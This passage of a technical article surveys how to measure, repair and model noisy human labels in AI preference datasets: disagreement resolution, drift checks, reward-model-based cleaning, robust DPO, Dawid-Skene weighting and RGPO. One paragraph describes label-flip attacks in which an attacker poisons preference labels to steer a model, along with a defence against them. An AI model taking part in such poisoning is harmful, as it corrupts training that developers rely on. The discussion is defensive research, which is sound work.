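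Outside judges must also be independent of whatever is being tested. For *ShiJianBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI investment advisers, two people who hadn't helped develop the guidelines used them to label 30 conversations. Their agreement was 0.90 for logic and 0.78 for realism, compared with 0.75 and 0.71 between the original annotators. The guidelines evidently make sense to people who missed the earlier discussions. But the newcomers followed the same guidelines, so their agreement can't show whether investors would judge the advice the same way.

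The objection is weaker when annotators are supposed to apply the designers' policy, because training is then meant to teach them the trainer's view, provided that the trainer represents the policy correctly. Even then, two trainers may interpret the policy differently, as may have happened at the two companies that supplied annotators to Wang and colleagues.

### Settling the disagreements that remain

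Some disagreements remain after all calibration rounds. Kraus and Kroll list several ways a team can handle them. It can take the majority label, have the annotators discuss each case, or ask another annotator to break the tie independently. It can also treat disagreement as a sign that an item is hard, and either exclude the item or move it to a separate test set.

Which option makes sense depends on what the annotators are judging. Kraus and Kroll use a scale with three levels:

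- Surface facts, such as how many words a response contains. A disagreement means that someone has made a mistake, so the team should find it.
- Patterns that guidelines can define but that leave some real ambiguity, such as what an unclear image shows. Reasonable people may still differ on a few items.
- Judgments that draw on personal beliefs and experience, such as whether a remark is sexist. Here the spread of answers is itself information, and settling on one label would destroy it.

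Mistakes occur at all three levels, so a team can preserve disagreement without accepting every label. Kraus and Kroll suggest running a small pilot and asking whether clearer instructions would resolve the disagreements. If clearer instructions wouldn't, the team should stop trying to remove those disagreements through training.

The researchers followed this advice when they compared two filters meant to keep inappropriate questions from a workplace chatbot. They asked 80 people whether each of 50 questions flagged only by the stricter filter needed a subjective or value-based answer. Agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.21. Instead of forcing a consensus, the researchers averaged about 16 answers per question and chose the stricter filter because the averages for most questions leaned towards "yes". That choice is open to doubt because the participants judged whether the questions were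 subjective, not whether the chatbot should refuse them.

When annotators must agree on a single label in a meeting, the most senior or confident person may wear down the others. This is less likely if everyone writes down their reasons beforehand and points to evidence in the response. For *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, two annotators met and resolved 80 disputed decisions using evidence from the agents' work. They also kept the original labels. Any measure of agreement has to use those, because labels that people have settled together will always match.

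### Retesting for drift

The effects of training may wear off. The therapists trained by Watari and colleagues still outperformed the control group at a follow-up, but the whole trial lasted only a month. A labelling project can run for much longer, and annotators may grow impatient, copy each other's habits or get used to better responses as the models improve.

To detect drift, a team can set aside several sets of pairs at the start, matched for difficulty, and mix one into the ordinary work each month. Using a new set each time keeps annotators from repeating answers they remember. Suppose an annotator normally matches the reference labels on 34 of 40 such pairs. A score of 29 or lower would occur by chance only about 3% of the time, so it is a reason to look more closely. In a team of 50, one or two people will score that low by chance in a typical month, so the team should first talk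 with the annotator rather than dismiss them.

Teams still need these sets even if they measure agreement between annotators every month. If the whole team becomes stricter together, its members will agree as much as before, even though they now apply "unacceptable" differently. Only a comparison with labels from the start of the project would show the change.

A drop in scores can also follow a change in the guidelines, as it did in the study of psychological defences. After such a change, the team should update the reference labels before testing anyone against them. If an annotator really has drifted, the team can retrain that person and recheck their labels since their last good result.

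## Repairing labels after collection

A team that inherits a finished dataset can't retrain the people who labelled it, but it can flip a suspicious label, remove the pair, give the pair less weight in training, or leave the pair unchanged.

The best choice depends on how many of the flagged labels are actually wrong. Suppose software flags 100 labels, of which 60 are wrong, 20 are right, and 20 belong to pairs in which neither response is better. Flipping all of them would leave 60 right and 20 wrong, a clear improvement. But if 30 were wrong and 50 right, flipping would do more harm than good. Removing the pairs is the cautious option because it leaves no wrong labels among them in either case, and it's the only option that gets rid of the 20 arbitrary labels.

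### Source-aware cleaning

In the first version of their study, Yeh and colleagues used their six sources of unreliability to choose a treatment for each group of labels in Anthropic-HH. They call the method source-aware cleaning:

1. Eight publicly available reward models score both responses in every pair. Each model that scores the chosen response higher counts as one vote for the original label.
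2. If a label gets no votes, the method flips it, because mislabelling was the most common problem in this group.
3. If a label from the harmlessness part of the dataset gets one to three votes, the method removes the pair, because both responses are often bad.
4. The method keeps everything else, including subjective requests and pairs on which people apply different criteria or thresholds, to preserve the variety of opinion.

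The method flips about 7% of the labels, removes about 8% of the pairs and leaves the other 85% unchanged. It needs no human work. Seven of the eight models each score the whole dataset in under five hours on one graphics processor, and the largest takes 20 hours.

The vote count only roughly indicates why a label was contradicted. Yeh and colleagues examined contradicted labels in the no-vote group and found that more than a third weren't mistakes. When both responses are harmful, flipping the label just replaces one arbitrary winner with another.

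### What the 77% result shows

Yeh and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on the original data and another on the cleaned data, both with DPO. GPT-4o then compared their responses to 100 prompts. The model trained on cleaned data won or tied 77% of the time. With three other training algorithms, the figure was 71% to 73%.

The 77% win-or-tie rate has a margin of error of about 8 points because it comes from a sample of 100 prompts. Counting ties as successes also raises the figure. If two equally good models tied on 20% of prompts, each would win or tie 60% of the time. Even so, the cleaned model lost only 23% of comparisons, which is good evidence that GPT-4o preferred its responses.

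The researchers also report that accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%. This is much weaker evidence because each model was tested on its own version of the test set. Cleaning makes a test set easier by removing disputed pairs and flipping labels that reward models rate as implausible. Suppose a model's predictions match 72% of the original test labels, but only 20% of those the method would flip and 40% of those it would remove. If the test set has the same proportions of flipped and removed labels as the whole dataset, the same model would score about 80% on the cleaned version without retraining. A fair comparison would test both models on the same pairs, ideally with labels from new annotators.

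A separate reward model, which wasn't one of the eight, scored responses to the full test set:

| Treatment of the training data | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None | 5.30 |
| Flip labels with no votes | 6.00 |
| Source-aware cleaning | 7.32 |
| Remove every pair with three votes or fewer | 7.14 |
| Flip every label with three votes or fewer | 7.40 |

Source-aware cleaning differs from the method in the second row only in removing low-agreement harmlessness pairs, so that step seems to account for most of the gain. But flipping every label with three votes or fewer, whatever the likely cause, scored slightly higher. The experiment is therefore better evidence for cleaning in general than for matching the treatment to the source of error.

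### Do reward models know better than people?

Source-aware cleaning assumes that when eight reward models contradict a person, the person is probably wrong. Yeh and colleagues chose the models for their high scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. But the eight scored between 50.7% and 76.8% on its hard chat questions, where guessing would score 50%.

High scores on RewardBench don't guarantee good judgment elsewhere. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the committee's top-ranked model scored 90.4% on RewardBench but only 60.6% on a benchmark of real human preferences. Noise in those preferences explains only part of the shortfall, since the paper's best model scored 79.8% on the same benchmark.

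The eight models aren't independent judges either. If each were right on 60% of pairs and erred independently, all eight would agree on fewer than 2% of pairs. They agreed on 44%. Easy pairs explain some of this, but shared training data probably contributes too. Six models learned partly from UltraFeedback, and five learned partly from Anthropic-HH itself, so those five may have picked up the errors that its annotators shared. A committee like this can catch isolated errors but will tend to miss those that many annotators made.

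*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), an audit of preference datasets, checked labels with a separate reward model and found that it often disagreed with GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback. The audit describes the pairs on which they disagreed as potentially misaligned. These pairs are candidates for a human check, because a disagreement between two automatic judges doesn't show which is right.

Liu and colleagues found that human checking matters and that annotators need help to do it well. Starting from the same reward model, they added pairs filtered in different ways. Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. In another experiment, the gain was 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, and 3.2 when they also had search engines, AI tools and guidance written for each pair.

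Flipping labels worked well once human judgments guided it. The researchers used verified labels to train a reward model and to give language models similar examples to follow, then sorted 40 million pairs and kept 26 million. Adding back discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the best model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6.

### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. Some methods flag labels that a language model or a committee of six reward models contradicts. Others ignore the labels and select prompts by complexity or variety. The table shows the average reward, again according to a separate reward model, after training Llama-3-8B with DPO:

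| Treatment | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Flip if all six models contradict the label | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Remove if all six contradict it | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Flip if most contradict it | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove if most contradict it | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |

The first step of source-aware cleaning, flipping labels that every model contradicts, helped on Anthropic-HH but lowered the reward on the other three datasets. Removing pairs whose labels most models contradicted gave the highest reward of any method on all four datasets. Removal also beat no cleaning in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and training algorithm, and in 15 of 20 combinations of dataset and base model.

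To see why removal did better, Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs that the majority rule flagged in HelpSteer2. Many had poor prompts, such as a greeting, a vague question, or a request to describe products without any product data. Flipping a label can't fix a bad prompt, and some of the flagged labels were already correct.

Dropping poor prompts may explain much of the benefit. One method kept only the 6,000 prompts with the most complex requests, without using the labels. On Anthropic-HH, its model won or tied 76% of comparisons with the model trained on uncleaned data, against 70.5% for majority removal, but its results were less consistent across base models.

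The PKU-SafeRLHF results are hard to explain by data quality alone. Removing the labels that all six models contradicted roughly halved the reward, but removing a larger set that includes those labels raised it by a third. Training may vary a lot from run to run, in which case the smaller differences in the table mean little. Yeh and Li also point out that nobody knows which labels were wrong, so the benchmark can't measure how many errors each method caught or how many good labels it threw away.

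### Training that expects wrong labels

Instead of finding the wrong labels, a team can change the training penalty to allow for them. Suppose each label has a chance ε of being the wrong way round. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use the penalty

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)L - \varepsilon L'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

where *L* is the ordinary penalty for the recorded label and *L*′ is the penalty for the opposite label. If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, the ordinary penalty is 0.31 for a label favouring A and 1.31 for one favouring B. With ε = 0.1, these become 0.19 and 1.44. If A is truly better, 90% of labels will favour it, and the average penalty will be 0.31, the same as with error-free labels.

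The formula fails at ε = 0.5, when labels carry no information. The team also has to guess ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that 5% to 20% covers most real annotation noise. But if slips caused all the disagreement between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators, and both groups slipped equally often, ε would be about 25%.

A single error rate can't describe errors that depend on the text. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate a separate error rate, ε, for each pair from features such as the length of the responses and the gap between their scores. During training, the method gives a pair nearly full weight when ε is low, less as ε rises, and none at 0.5, which amounts to removing it. Above 0.5, it flips the label.

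The new method did well when the researchers added errors. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, a small model predicted 51.9% of clean test labels correctly when trained with ordinary DPO and 70.8% when trained with the new method. However, the added errors followed the same kind of formula that the method fits. Without added errors, none of the four noise-robust methods tested beat ordinary DPO's 67.0% win rate on UltraFeedback, and only two beat ordinary DPO on a second dataset.

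Some wrong labels may be deliberate. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) assume that an attacker flips up to *K* labels to steer the model. Their defence removes or down-weights the *K* pairs with the greatest influence on training. Some of these pairs will have honest labels, so the defence introduces its own bias, which their proofs account for separately.

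### Estimating who is reliable

When several people have labelled each pair, their agreement gives some information about their accuracy. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method estimates the annotators' accuracy and the true labels together.

Suppose three annotators label the same 100 pairs. They all agree on 60. Annotator 1 is the lone dissenter on 5, annotator 2 on 10 and annotator 3 on 25. In a simple version of the method, each annotator has a single accuracy, and A and B are equally likely to be the better response:

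1. Take the majority label as a first guess at the truth. The annotators then look 95%, 90% and 75% accurate.
2. Use these accuracies to reconsider each label. When annotator 1 disagrees with the other two, the odds that the other two are right are

$$\frac{0.90}{0.10} \times \frac{0.75}{0.25} \div \frac{0.95}{0.05} = 1.42$$

which is a probability of 59%.

3. Recalculate the accuracies, counting each possible label in proportion to its probability.
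4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

The accuracies settle at 98%, 86% and 71%. With these accuracies, annotator 1 has a 79% chance of being right when the other two both disagree with them, so the method uses annotator 1's label instead of the majority label on those five pairs.

The full version estimates how often each annotator gives each answer for each true label, so it can detect annotators who call a tie whenever the choice is close.

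The method assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently. If annotators 1 and 2 had consulted the same chatbot, they would agree unusually often and look like the most accurate on the team. Labels from a trusted source can help guard against this. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined the labels of two AI classifiers and used 400 human-checked items to set the starting values.

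### Reliability weighting in RGPO

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply this method to preference pairs under the name RGPO (reliability-guided preference optimization). They estimate whether each pair's true label is A, B or a tie, drop the ties, and give the remaining pairs more weight when reliable annotators agree. The weight is

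$$w = \frac{\tanh(1 - H) + 1}{2}$$

where *H* measures how evenly the reliability-weighted votes are split, from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for an even one. A unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88. With equally reliable annotators, a three-to-one vote gets 0.59 and an even split 0.50, so contested pairs that survive the first step still have considerable influence.

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on MultiPref and tested it on two automatic benchmarks. The first, AlpacaEval 2, corrects for response length:

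| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on majority labels | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO without the least confident labels | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| RGPO without the extra weighting | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

The estimated labels contributed more than the weighting. Results with other models and algorithms varied. With Qwen2.5-7B and DPO, the Arena-Hard score fell from 78.2% to 77.1%, but with SimPO, another algorithm, it rose from 82.8% to 85.2%.

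Much of the gain could come from removing contested pairs rather than from estimating annotators' reliability. RGPO classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under the ordinary rule, and dropped them all. A team could test this by removing the same number of pairs, chosen for having the closest votes, without using reliability estimates.

The HelpSteer2 results add to this doubt. The dataset doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone listed first as one annotator, everyone listed second as another, and so on. The AlpacaEval 2 gain was 3.0 points, slightly larger than the 2.8 points on MultiPref, where they used real annotator identities. They argue that the positions still capture systematic differences in how people rated. But HelpSteer2 called in extra annotators only when the first three disagreed, so a person's position may mainly indicate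 how contested the pair was.

### Using comparisons to repair training examples

Developers usually train a model on example answers written by people before preference training, which uses people's comparisons of answers. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, found that when both the examples and the comparisons are unreliable, using the comparisons to correct the examples helps more than using them for preference training.

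DPO has a setting that limits how far the model can move from its starting point. With unreliable comparisons, a loose limit lets the model learn the annotators' errors. A tight limit prevents that, but it also keeps the model from unlearning the mistakes it picked up from the examples. Ye and colleagues avoid this dilemma by retraining from scratch in each round:

1. Split the examples into two halves and train a model on each.
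2. Have each model answer the prompts from the half it hasn't seen.
3. Ask annotators to compare each new answer with the original example.
4. Replace the original when they prefer the new answer, up to a limit such as 15% of the examples.
5. Train a new model on the revised examples, then repeat.

Replacing the original answers that annotators reject can improve a dataset even if the annotators aren't very accurate. Suppose the new answer is right and the original wrong on 20% of prompts, while the original is right and the new answer wrong on 10%. If annotators pick the correct answer on 60% of these prompts, the replacements would correct 12% of all examples and spoil 4%.

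The method beat DPO in all four settings of a simulation that covered mathematics, database code and safe instruction-following, with small language models used in place of unreliable annotators. In the same simulation, replacing examples without using comparisons made the model worse. The researchers then hired people to write 1,000 example answers, spending one to two minutes on each, and to make comparisons in under a minute. The method again improved the model more than DPO did. One person had described a "random forest", a machine learning technique, as an unmapped forest, and another annotator replaced this with a correct answer from the model.

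Time pressure differs from lacking the knowledge to judge, and the human comparisons were fairly reliable. The study also didn't test RLHF with a separate reward model. A team with an existing preference dataset would need new comparisons, because its old ones compare two model responses rather than a response with an example.

### The case for keeping disagreement

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that every pair has one true label. If 30% of annotators consistently want short answers and the rest want long ones, the method will treat the 30% as unreliable and give their labels less weight. Ghafouri and colleagues instead propose weighting annotators by how consistently they answer repeated or reworded questions. Someone with an unusual but stable preference would keep full weight. The researchers haven't tested this weighting in training.

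In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that picking one winner discards other responses that people find acceptable. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge three responses to each of 107 prompts, with three people per prompt. Participants could accept any number of responses. On 79% of prompts, at least two responses had majority support.

For example, Malaysia's independence could be dated to 1957, when Malaya gained independence, or to 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. On a question about using Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted a practical answer about corporate life, and two also accepted one about language and national identity.

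The 79% figure mainly shows that participants accepted most of what they saw. They accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had done so at random, 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. Their written explanations are better evidence that they had sensible reasons for accepting different answers.

The study also didn't train a reward model. A reward model keeps the losing response and can give two acceptable responses similarly high scores. The danger is greatest when the data record only which response won, because training then pushes the scores apart.

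One way to keep the disagreement is to train on the share of votes. If annotators split three to two, the best-fitting score gap is 0.41, whereas a wider gap always fits a simple "A wins" label better. The distributional reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested go further by learning a spread of scores for each response.

Keeping disagreement makes less sense when annotators disagree because some of them missed an error.

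### What repair can't recover

Some problems can still be fixed years later because the evidence is in the text. A new annotator can spot a mislabelled pair or reject both responses if both are harmful, and a specialist can find a factual error that the original annotators missed.

Other problems depend on information that nobody recorded. Nobody can now find out whether the person asking about San Diego was travelling with children. A new annotator can guess, or the team can invent a family and relabel the pair for that family, but neither recovers what the original label meant.

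Whether a team can correct for annotators' different criteria and thresholds depends on what the dataset records. With annotator IDs and enough labels per person, the team can estimate what each annotator valued. If the labels are ratings of single responses, it can also estimate how strict each annotator was. Neither estimate is possible if the dataset has only one anonymous forced choice per pair. Many datasets publish only a combined label for each example. This also rules out methods such as *RA-DPO* (2026), which trains models to detect sexism and favours examples on which annotators agreed.

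Collecting even one extra detail with each label can make a repair possible. Repeat judgments for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed that slight preferences were unstable, so the researchers tested their models only on pairs where people had called one response "much better". They could do this because the form had asked how strong each preference was.
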